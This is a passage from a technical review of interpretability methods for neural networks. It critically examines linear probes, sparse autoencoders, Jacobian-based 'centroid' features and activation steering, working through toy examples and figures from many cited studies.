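| Best linear classifier (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 0.78 | 0.47 | 80% |
| First principal component (0.76, 0.65) | 41° | 0.76 | 1.34 | 61% |

Researchers usually apply principal component analysis to differences between activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers put each text into a template that asks the model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, the text contains. They save the activation at the last token, subtract activations in pairs, and take the first principal component of the differences. If the pairs are well matched, most of the shared noise cancels and the resulting direction is close to the difference of means.

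Standard software subtracts the average of its inputs before finding the principal component. If every difference is "honest minus dishonest", this step removes the difference of means and leaves only the noise. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the step or by varying the order of subtraction from one difference to the next. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so researchers still need some labels to tell which end stands for honesty.

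### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also needs no labels, and it finds thousands of directions at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual equations. An encoder turns the activation h into m coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

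The function f sets negative values to zero. The vectors d₁ to d_m are the columns of the decoder matrix, and they are the candidate feature directions. Here m is often 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions. Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases as the coefficients become larger or more numerous. Implementations usually fix each column's length at one, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns. Newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients.

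Minimizing the loss can merge features that often occur together. Suppose features A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are both active at strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1). Two separate columns rebuild it at a penalty of 2λ, while one combined column along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with a single coefficient of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The combined column therefore gives a lower loss than separate columns when A and B usually appear together in the training texts, but not when they usually appear apart.

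The loss also does not depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Researchers assign meanings to the columns later by examining the texts that activate each one or by asking a language model to describe those texts.

### Choosing the feature and the token

In the Othello model described earlier, from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached only 62–75%. Taken alone, the lower accuracy would look like evidence that the model stores the board in a nonlinear format.

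Both results can be true of the same activations. Let m be +1 for a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add weighted copies of m and t, but no weighted sum reproduces their product. If the test had included only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and the probe for colour would have succeeded as well. The result therefore depended on the choice of feature and inputs. Bartoszcze and colleagues still cite a model's record of the board state during a game as an example of a highly nonlinear representation.

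Detection also depends on which tokens are read. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) computed readings along concept directions at every token of texts and images. In one set of images, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. The reliable signal was in the few highest readings. On a set of texts labelled with emotions, they measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. F1 was 0.21 when they read only the last token, 0.28 when they averaged over tokens, and 0.45 when they relied on the highest readings. A weak result at the last token may therefore mean only that the researcher read the wrong token.

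### Controls for a reading result

Accuracy on the examples used to train a probe is nearly useless, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 activations, even with random labels. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on held-out data that contains no near-duplicates of the training examples. Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. To check whether choosing the best layer had inflated their scores, they made that choice using only the training data, and the scores changed by at most 0.026. AUC was 0.926 on unseen paraphrases of the answers.

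Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how it performs when the labels are unrelated to the activations. With 200 balanced test examples, chance gives accuracies of roughly 43–57%. If probes trained on shuffled labels regularly score higher than that, information is leaking from the training set into the test set. This could happen if paraphrases of one question shared a random label and appeared in both sets. Shuffling does not detect a confound, because it removes the confound's correlation with the labels along with the feature's. Researchers have to test the confound directly, as Cho and colleagues did by training a probe on answer length alone, which reached an AUC of only 0.54.

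Probing an untrained model tests whether training made the feature readable. Much of what distinguishes one input token from another survives multiplication by random matrices, so a probe can succeed even on a network with random weights. If a probe identifies verbs equally well in a random network, its success on the trained one is no evidence that the model learned to represent verbs. Probing checkpoints saved during training also shows when probes begin to succeed.

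If a nonlinear probe scores the same as a linear one, the linear format accounts for what the nonlinear probe can find. Cho and colleagues compared their linear probe with nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, and all scored within 0.02 of it. If the nonlinear probe does much better, as in the modular division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the information is present in another format. However, a powerful enough probe may compute the feature itself. A small network could work out a piece's colour from "mine" and "whose turn", even if the language model never computes colour.

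Even a probe that passes these tests may fail on another dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other datasets, their average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the AUC was 0.18 to 0.47, below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a cosine similarity of 0.08.

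A change in noise cannot explain an AUC below 0.5. In the two-coordinate example, reversing the correlation lowers the original classifier's AUC from 0.88 to 0.66 but keeps the two classes in the right order. The AUC falls below 0.5 only if the difference between correct and incorrect answers points the opposite way along the probe. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. A direction found on TruthfulQA alone therefore represents, at best, correctness on that dataset.

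### How much SAE directions depend on the training data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem even though they use no labels. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the refusal direction, which is associated with declining harmful requests, in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on the model's activations over web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable decoder columns. The most relevant column was coarse and steered the model less well than the refusal direction. An SAE trained on chat data gave a sparser and more interpretable reconstruction. Since both SAEs were trained on the same model, the difference came from the texts.

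Changing only the random starting weights also changes which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 columns on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 columns each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two columns as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7. By this standard, a column reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most columns appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

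The unstable columns were active less often, responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and could be removed in large numbers with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that these columns divide up the same reproducible subspace in different ways. This is a fairly weak regularity, since the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's.

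*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that SAE directions are not merely products of their training data. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that, under certain conditions, a good SAE of limited size recovers the features most common in its training data. SAEs trained on different data should then share the features that are common in both sets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using five different selections of training text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in an SAE trained on a different selection. For principal components, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

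In spaces of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, random directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so these matches are not due to chance. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 columns also had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 columns. But 41–74% of directions had no match across datasets, and embeddings may differ from the residual streams of models that generate text.

The same account would explain the refusal case, because refusals are presumably rare in web text and common in chats. An experiment with artificial data is also consistent with it. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore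 reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features, mainly the rare ones. This is a concern for safety work if the features of interest, such as deception, seldom occur in the training texts.

### Interpretable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-model control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 columns from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the column most, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the column. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks. As a further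 control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with a new random vector every time the token appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

This last control suggests that random networks yield describable features because every occurrence of a word still starts from the same embedding. An SAE can therefore find a column that responds to "span", for example, and a language model can describe it perfectly. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter replied to Heap and colleagues that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that all the examples their paper showed from random models were of this kind. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had already tried a random one-layer model in their first SAE paper, in 2023. They had found many single-token features there, and others they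 could not sensibly interpret.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the reply. In trained models, the columns in later layers responded to an increasingly varied set of tokens, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

Other common measures have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder columns frozen at random values. For each concept, they picked the single column that best predicted it. At one sparsity setting, the frozen SAE's accuracy was 0.70, the same as a fully trained one's. Among 73,728 columns, some will correlate with almost any concept.

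Their headline comparison is less damaging than it looks, because it uses columns that could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Such a column can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was originally orthogonal to, which is far above chance. With fully frozen columns, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one SAE design, so training does improve the directions. But several of the standard scores barely reflect this improvement. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics.

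### What reading alone establishes

A successful reading with these controls establishes a formation claim for the layer, token position and kind of input tested, but it does not identify a single direction. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 0), (1, −0.8) and every direction between them separate the classes better than chance, and later layers might use any of them or none. A convincing description of an SAE column establishes even less, because it may fit only the examples that activate the column most strongly.

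A model's output may not reflect a feature that can be read from its activations. Using TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether given answers were true. The probability it assigned to "true" separated correct answers from common misconceptions with an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Classifying the same model's activations by the nearer class mean scored 0.93. Reading the activations does not show whether later layers did not use this information, used it for something else, or used it but had its effect outweighed by other influences.

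## Evidence from the network's local input-output map: features as centroids

A probe can detect a feature in the activations whether or not later layers use it. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) try to track use more closely by looking for linear directions among vectors called centroids instead of among activations. Each input has a centroid, which summarises how the network's output would respond to small changes in that input. If the network stores a feature but doesn't use it, the feature should not appear in the centroids.

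### Regions and their affine maps

The idea comes from networks built with ReLU units. A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged, so each unit is either off or on. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

f(x) = A x + b

When a unit switches, A and b change, so the network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own A and b. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) showed that the number of regions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of units.

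A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and one output, h₁ + 2h₂. Its regions are the four quadrants of the plane. At (1, 1) both units are on, and the output is x₁ + 2x₂. At (1, −1) the second unit is off, and the output is x₁.

### The centroid

The Jacobian, J, is a matrix of slopes. Each row belongs to one output and lists how fast that output changes with each input. Inside a region of a ReLU network, J is the same as A. The centroid at input x is

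μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ **1**

where **1** is a vector of ones. The formula adds up the rows of the Jacobian, so μ gives the slope of the sum of all the outputs. The example network has only one output, and its centroids are (1, 2) at the first input and (1, 0) at the second. Setting the second output weight to zero, so that the output becomes h₁ alone, removes the difference:

| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
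|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation (h₁, h₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 | 1 |
| Centroid | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Output h₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Centroid for output h₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both versions of the network have the same hidden activations, and a probe on them can always detect whether x₂ is positive. The centroids contain this information only when the network's output depends on it.

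The name "centroid" comes from the geometry of a single ReLU layer. Each unit contributes the larger of zero and an affine function, so the sum of the layer's outputs at x is the largest of the sums that the different regions' maps would give there. An input therefore belongs to the region q for which μ_q · x + β_q is largest, where β_q is the sum of the entries of b in that region. Rearranging this, the input belongs to the region with the smallest value of

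‖x − μ_q‖² − τ_q, with τ_q = ‖μ_q‖² + 2β_q

Without τ, each region would consist of the points closest to its centroid. The correction τ shifts the boundaries, so a centroid can lie outside its own region. A boundary is still perpendicular to the difference between the centroids on either side. In the example, (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the line x₂ = 0. In deeper networks, each layer divides the previous layer's regions into smaller ones.

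*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses "centroid" to mean the centre of a cluster of activations. Walker and colleagues' centroid instead depends on the network's slopes and cannot be computed from recorded activations alone.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, on the Alignment Forum, had already raised the possibility of finding directions in the on-off patterns of a network's units. It warned that these directions would probably interact and that, if so, researchers could not understand the network simply by adding them up. *GrokAlign* (2025) studied when the centroid becomes a multiple of the input during training. Walker lists it alongside another 2025 paper, *Centroid Affinity*, which proposed that networks represent features through centroids.

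Lee and colleagues classify *Centroid Affinity* among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, which seems too strong. A feature that has a direction among the centroids can also have one among the activations, as the sign of x₂ does in the example. A counterexample would require evidence that a linear probe on the activations fails.

### What becomes approximate in a transformer

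Transformers have no exact regions of this kind, because their feedforward blocks usually use smooth functions instead of ReLU and the softmax in attention is also smooth. The slopes therefore change continuously with the input. ReLU has a slope of 1 at an input of 1 and a slope of 0 at −1. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, has slopes of about 1.08 and −0.08 at these points and 0.5 at zero.

One backward pass still computes the centroid, because the formula needs only slopes. But f(x) ≈ A x + b now holds only close to x, and no boundary separates one map from the next. The geometric results therefore describe a transformer only as well as a ReLU-like network approximates it. Walker and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in a small network and found that the arrangement of the centroids barely changed. This gives some support for applying the results to feedforward blocks, but the network had no attention.

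### What the theory assumes

Walker and colleagues define a feature as a characteristic of the input that the network both extracts and uses. They call a characteristic "spurious" if the network extracts it but does not use it. They hypothesise that a feature corresponds to a set of regions whose boundaries are nearly parallel. Since each boundary is perpendicular to the difference between neighbouring centroids, parallel boundaries make all these differences point the same way, and the centroids fall along a line. If the cosine between any two boundaries' perpendiculars is at least 1 − ε, the centroids deviate from the line by an amount roughly proportional to √(2ε).

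This derivation supports the step from parallel boundaries to lines of centroids, but it gives no reason to think that a feature such as whiskers corresponds to a set of parallel boundaries. The result is also weaker for later layers. Expressing a later layer's centroids in the input space requires multiplying them by the slopes of the earlier layers, which differ between regions. If the inputs fall into m regions of the earlier layers, one line of centroids at the later layer can become m lines in the input space.

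A separate lemma is supposed to show that ordinary probing detects only extraction. It states that if a ReLU network has consistently different on-off patterns for two groups of inputs, then a hyperplane separates the groups' activations at some layer. The proof assumes that some single unit is active for only one of the groups, so that the boundary where this unit switches is the hyperplane. But patterns can differ consistently without any such unit. In the example network, take one group whose coordinates have opposite signs and one whose coordinates have the same sign:

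| Group | Input | On-off pattern | Output h₁ + 2h₂ | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | (1, −1) | on, off | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Opposite signs | (−1, 1) | off, on | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Same sign | (1, 1) | on, on | 3 | (1, 2) |
| Same sign | (−1, −1) | off, off | 0 | (0, 0) |

The groups share no pattern, but each unit is on for one member of each group. No line separates the groups' inputs, hidden activations or centroids, and no threshold separates their outputs. The lemma is therefore true only if "consistently different" means that one unit tells the groups apart. If a network classified the groups correctly through a linear output step, its last hidden layer would have to separate them, but that would follow from the output step. This counterexample and the objections below do not come from a published critique, but readers can check most of them from the definitions alone.

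Even where the lemma holds, it equates using a feature with changing the local map, but a network can use a feature without changing its map. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 3) lie in the same region of the example network and have the same centroid, (1, 2), but the outputs are 3 and 7. The centroid's second entry shows that the output responds to x₂ but doesn't give the value of x₂, so a probe on the centroids could not tell these two inputs apart. This could be a serious omission in transformers, where the residual stream carries information forward by addition.

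### Tests on vision models

The clearest support comes from a problem where the experimenters knew what the network had to learn. Walker and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside a star-shaped polygon. When they sampled points along the star's edges, the centroids separated into distinct lines, and the network's regions had roughly parallel boundaries along the edges. The second hidden layer captured three coarse sectors outside the star, and the third captured the full outline. Two other shapes gave similar results.

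The right answer is less certain with real images. In a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, principal component analysis separated the centroids for two kinds of texture into different directions, but the activations might separate them just as well. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Walker and colleagues moved along the straight line between two images and measured how many dimensions the nearby centroids occupied. The number fell further between a 3 and a 6 than between a 4 and a 9, which look more alike. The activations showed no such difference, but the comparison covers only two pairs of digits.

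Walker and colleagues tested whether centroids leave out features the network doesn't use. They worked with FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten categories. They gave each image one of ten colours and varied the correlation between colour and category from zero to full, where colour alone was enough to identify the category. They trained a convolutional network on the images, then trained linear probes to read the colour from its activations or its centroids. The probes on activations could read the colour even when it was random, but those on centroids could read it only to the extent that it was relevant to the category.

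The result for random colours supports the hypothesis, since these colours could not help the network classify garments and the centroids kept little information about them. The rise in accuracy at higher correlations is harder to interpret, because a probe can then predict the colour from the garment, and the same rise could appear in a network that ignored colour. If the colour matches the category on half of the images and is random on the rest, a probe that identifies every garment but has no direct information about colour will name the colour correctly 55% of the time. At full correlation, it will always be right.

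Walker and colleagues also studied DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of vision transformer that learn from images without labels. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations and the centroids of each model's last feedforward block. For each DINOv2 column, they then found the DINOv3 column with the highest cosine. These cosines were high for centroids, but only about 0.4 for a large proportion of the columns learned from activations. Walker and colleagues infer that these columns are spurious, reasoning that DINOv3 refines DINOv2's features and should therefore share them.

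A failure to match is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, because Paulo and Belrose's repeated training runs showed that columns can differ even when the model and the data are the same. There is no general reason for two separately trained networks to store the same feature along the same coordinates, so the high cosines between the centroid dictionaries need explaining. A trivial cause is possible if the researcher treats a block and its skip connection as one component, because every centroid in both models then includes the same vector of ones, whatever the models have learned. Repeating the comparison with an untrained model would show how much of the agreement comes from such causes.

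Walker and colleagues next compared the dictionaries within DINOv2, using Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained a linear classifier on the pattern of active columns for each photograph. The classifier was more accurate on new photographs with the centroid dictionary than with the activation dictionary, and more of the centroid dictionary's columns became active on those photographs. They also looked up the eight nearest neighbours of a golf ball photograph. The neighbours showed white balls with black text when they used the centroid dictionary, and a mixture of white and orange balls when they used the activation dictionary.

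These properties are useful for sorting photographs, but they provide little evidence about use. DINOv2 has no class labels to predict, so what counts as use depends on the task that someone builds on top of it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that different tasks draw on different families of concepts in DINOv2. For example, segmentation relies on boundary concepts, and depth estimation relies on three families of visual cues. A centroid computed at the last block does not specify any of these tasks.

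A centroid computed from the pixels can also serve as a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input that matter to the network. Walker and colleagues averaged the centroids of many slightly altered copies of an image and obtained recognisable outlines of the object. The outlines were much clearer in a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. In networks with random weights, the maps contained no information, which is an advantage over several older gradient-based maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that those older maps look much the same before and after training.

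### How a sum can hide a used feature

Adding up the rows of the Jacobian can discard a feature that the network uses. Suppose the example network has two outputs, h₂ and −h₂. At (1, 1) the outputs are 1 and −1, and at (1, −1) they are both zero, so they depend on x₂. But the rows of the Jacobian at (1, 1) are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to (0, 0). The centroid at (1, −1) is also (0, 0), so neither centroid shows that the network uses x₂.

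The centroid also depends on the coordinates used for the outputs. Rotating the two outputs by 45 degrees turns them into √2 h₂ and 0, and the centroid at input (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41). So rotating the residual stream can change the centroid of a block that writes to it, even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

In common architectures, the sum is also a poor choice because it can change without affecting the network's predictions. Adding the same amount to every class score raises their sum but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and the predictions can change completely while the sum stays the same. In GPT-2, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries before any later block reads them. The sum of the numbers that a feedforward block adds to the stream therefore has no effect on the rest of the network, but the block's centroid measures only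 how this sum responds to the input. Subtracting the mean from each neuron's output weights, so that they add up to zero, would make every centroid of the block zero without changing GPT-2's predictions.

Centroids can still be informative in practice, because the output weights of real neurons do not usually add up to zero. For a feedforward block with one hidden layer, the centroid is

μ = g₁s₁w₁ + g₂s₂w₂ + … + g_n s_n w_n

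where gᵢ is the current slope of neuron i, sᵢ is the sum of its output weights and wᵢ is the vector of its input weights. The slopes are close to 0 for neurons that are off and close to 1 for neurons that are strongly on. The centroid thus records which neurons are responsive, and this may be enough to sort images or statements. But in GPT-2 and DINOv2 it weights each neuron by a number that the later normalisation makes irrelevant. Llama's normalisation does not subtract the average, so there only the more general objections apply.

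Other summaries of the Jacobian avoid the cancellation. The average gradient outer product averages JᵀJ over inputs. This squares the slopes, so opposite signs cannot cancel. For the outputs h₂ and −h₂, JᵀJ has a 2 in the entry for x₂. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues use this average in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* to study how networks learn features. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) follows how features form during training, using the slope of a single output score rather than the sum. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead train sparse autoencoders for language models that make the computation sparse as well as the activations.

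### Tests on language models

Walker and colleagues' first test on a language model looked for a neuron that others had already identified. In 2023, Clement and Joseph patched each neuron in one layer of GPT2-Large in turn and found one, in the feedforward block of layer 31, that is responsible for predicting the token "an". Walker and colleagues asked whether centroids could find it with less work. They scored each neuron by how much altering it changes the centroid:

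score = average over nearby points of ‖μ − μ′‖ / ‖μ‖

where μ′ is the centroid after the change. In the example network at (1, 1), switching off h₂ changes the centroid from (1, 2) to (1, 0), a score of 0.89. Switching off h₁ gives 0.45.

The experiment used a prompt that describes picking a pear from a pear tree, then stops just before naming what was picked from an apple tree. It averaged over 256 points near the last token's vector at the block's input. The known neuron scored in the 99.8th percentile. Its rank was stable when the neighbourhood size changed, and the scores varied little between random samples.

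The block has 5,120 neurons, so about ten scored at least as high, and someone who did not know the answer would still have to test them one by one. Walker and colleagues describe the method as a filter for irrelevant neurons, although they write in their abstract that it can "readily identify circuits". The score does not take the word "an" into account. Because it depends on the sum of each neuron's output weights, a neuron whose weights added up to zero would score zero however important it was. One success on one prompt does not show how often the filter would discard a neuron that matters.

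The second test concerned truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B. Walker and colleagues used mass-mean probes, which are based on the difference of means, on the feedforward block of layer 12. They trained the probes to distinguish likely from unlikely tokens in text that makes no factual claims, then tested them on several datasets of true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark. The probes built from centroids generalised better than those built from activations. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement and not merely the concept of truth.

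The experiment doesn't justify this conclusion. True statements are often more probable than false ones, so a probe that detects likely text could separate them without detecting truth. Better transfer from plausibility to truth may even mean that centroids distinguish the two less clearly, which would make them less useful for catching plausible falsehoods. A better test would use true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false ones to which it assigns high probability.

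Centroids also take longer to compute than activations on this model. Walker and colleagues say that extracting centroids takes around 10–15% longer, which matches their DINO experiment (8.7 seconds against 7.8) and their digit experiment (881 against 771). On Llama, however, it took about five times as long (2,329 seconds against 470).

### Sensitivity and intervention

A centroid describes how the output would respond to small changes in any part of the input, but computing it does not change any particular feature. Two inputs can have very different centroids and almost the same output. In the example network, the inputs (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) have centroids (1, 2) and (1, 0) but outputs 1.02 and 1. To show that a network uses a feature, an experiment has to alter that feature and find that the output changes as the claim predicts. Walker and colleagues alter individual neurons in GPT2-Large,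 but they measure the effect on the centroid, not on the predicted word.

In the clothing experiment, a researcher could give a shirt the colour that usually goes with boots and record whether the network classifies it as a boot. If this error occurred only in networks whose centroids carried the colour, that would be much better evidence that centroids track which features a network uses. A researcher could also intervene inside a network by adding a direction found among the centroids to the vector that enters the block. Turning a centroid direction into a steering vector requires a choice of inner product, and the result depends on that choice, because centroids are slopes and so change with the coordinates in the same way as probes do.

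## Evidence from adding a direction

Steering tests a use claim by changing an activation and running the rest of the network on the result. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the candidate direction and α is the steering strength. Most studies do this at every token position, or at every position from the end of the prompt onwards. Only a change in the model's output counts as evidence, since the projection onto v rises whatever the later layers do.

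Suppose that adding a candidate direction v for French to a model's activations makes the model answer English questions in French. This experiment establishes only that later layers respond to v. To conclude that v is the model's feature for French, we would also need evidence that French text normally shifts the activations along v, and that the model relies on this shift when it writes French without any intervention.

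The other two claims can both fail in a toy network whose activation has two entries, a and b, and whose score for French is a + 10b. On real inputs, a is 1 for French text and 0 for other text, while b is always 0. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), raises the score by 1, but adding (0, 1) raises it by 10, even though b carries no information on real inputs. Searching for the unit vector with the largest effect would give (0.10, 0.995), which is 84 degrees from the direction that carries the feature.

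### What a fair test needs

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a steering test needs random directions for comparison. Giving them the same length as v is a lenient control, because later layers respond only weakly to most random directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a stricter control, adjusting the strength of each direction until it had the same side effect on neutral sentences. They measured this side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. They steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions that the models had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share of abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7,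 9 and 1 points.

A test also has to measure behaviour other than the target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, distinguishes general side effects, such as lost fluency, from damage to behaviour closely related to the target. For example, a vector meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests should not change refusals of harmful ones. This check is needed even when a feature responds to only one concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), most features were sensitive to a single concept, but steering one of them often changed many concepts.

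Researchers should also try adding the direction at several strengths, because a weak addition may do nothing and a strong one may produce gibberish that happens to contain the right words. They should choose the best strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, since using the same prompts for both inflates the score.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used comparison of steering methods, follows most of these rules. It tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote training texts that contained it, and the supervised methods learned a direction from 144 labelled examples. To test detection, Wu and colleagues measured how well each direction separated new texts with the concept from texts without it, including texts that used a related word in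 another sense.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction at 14 strengths while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. They picked the best strength on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half.

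| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE column that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE column whose description matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A high detection score gives little indication of how well a vector will steer. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing the SAE column by its accuracy on the training texts greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce texts containing it. It steered better than any other added vector but worse than prompting.

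The detection scores are also weaker evidence about the models than they seem. A classifier that used word counts instead of activations reached 0.914, so most concepts could be detected from the vocabulary of the texts alone. The low scores for SAEs partly reflect bad labels, because the 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE columns, and an inaccurate description lowers its column's score.

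When prompted, these models can express the concepts fluently. A vector that reproduced everything a prompt changes in the activations should steer about as well as the prompt. The gap between steering and prompting suggests that most of these directions capture only part of that change, although a prompt also acts at many layers and positions that a single added vector does not reach.

An SAE's interpretability only weakly predicts how well its features work for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three models and found a rank correlation of only 0.298 between interpretability scores and steering scores. If two of these SAEs were picked at random, the more interpretable one would be better for steering about 65% of the time.

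### Predicting when steering works

Steering can work well for one behaviour and fail for another in the same model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using difference-of-means vectors and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between matched activations pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along v.

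Two datasets can have the same average difference, and so give the same steering vector, even if the individual differences agree much less in one dataset than in the other. For example, if two matched pairs have differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) also average to (1, 0), but their cosines with it are only 0.32. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

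Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of a line: how much the model's preference for the target answer rises with each unit of steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

squared length of the difference of means / total variance within the two groups

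which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Controlling for the dataset or the layer lowered it only to 0.74. If the vectors keep their natural lengths, part of this correlation is mechanical, since a longer vector pushes harder and also has a larger ratio. But the average cosine between the individual differences and v, which ignores overall length, predicted steerability almost as well.

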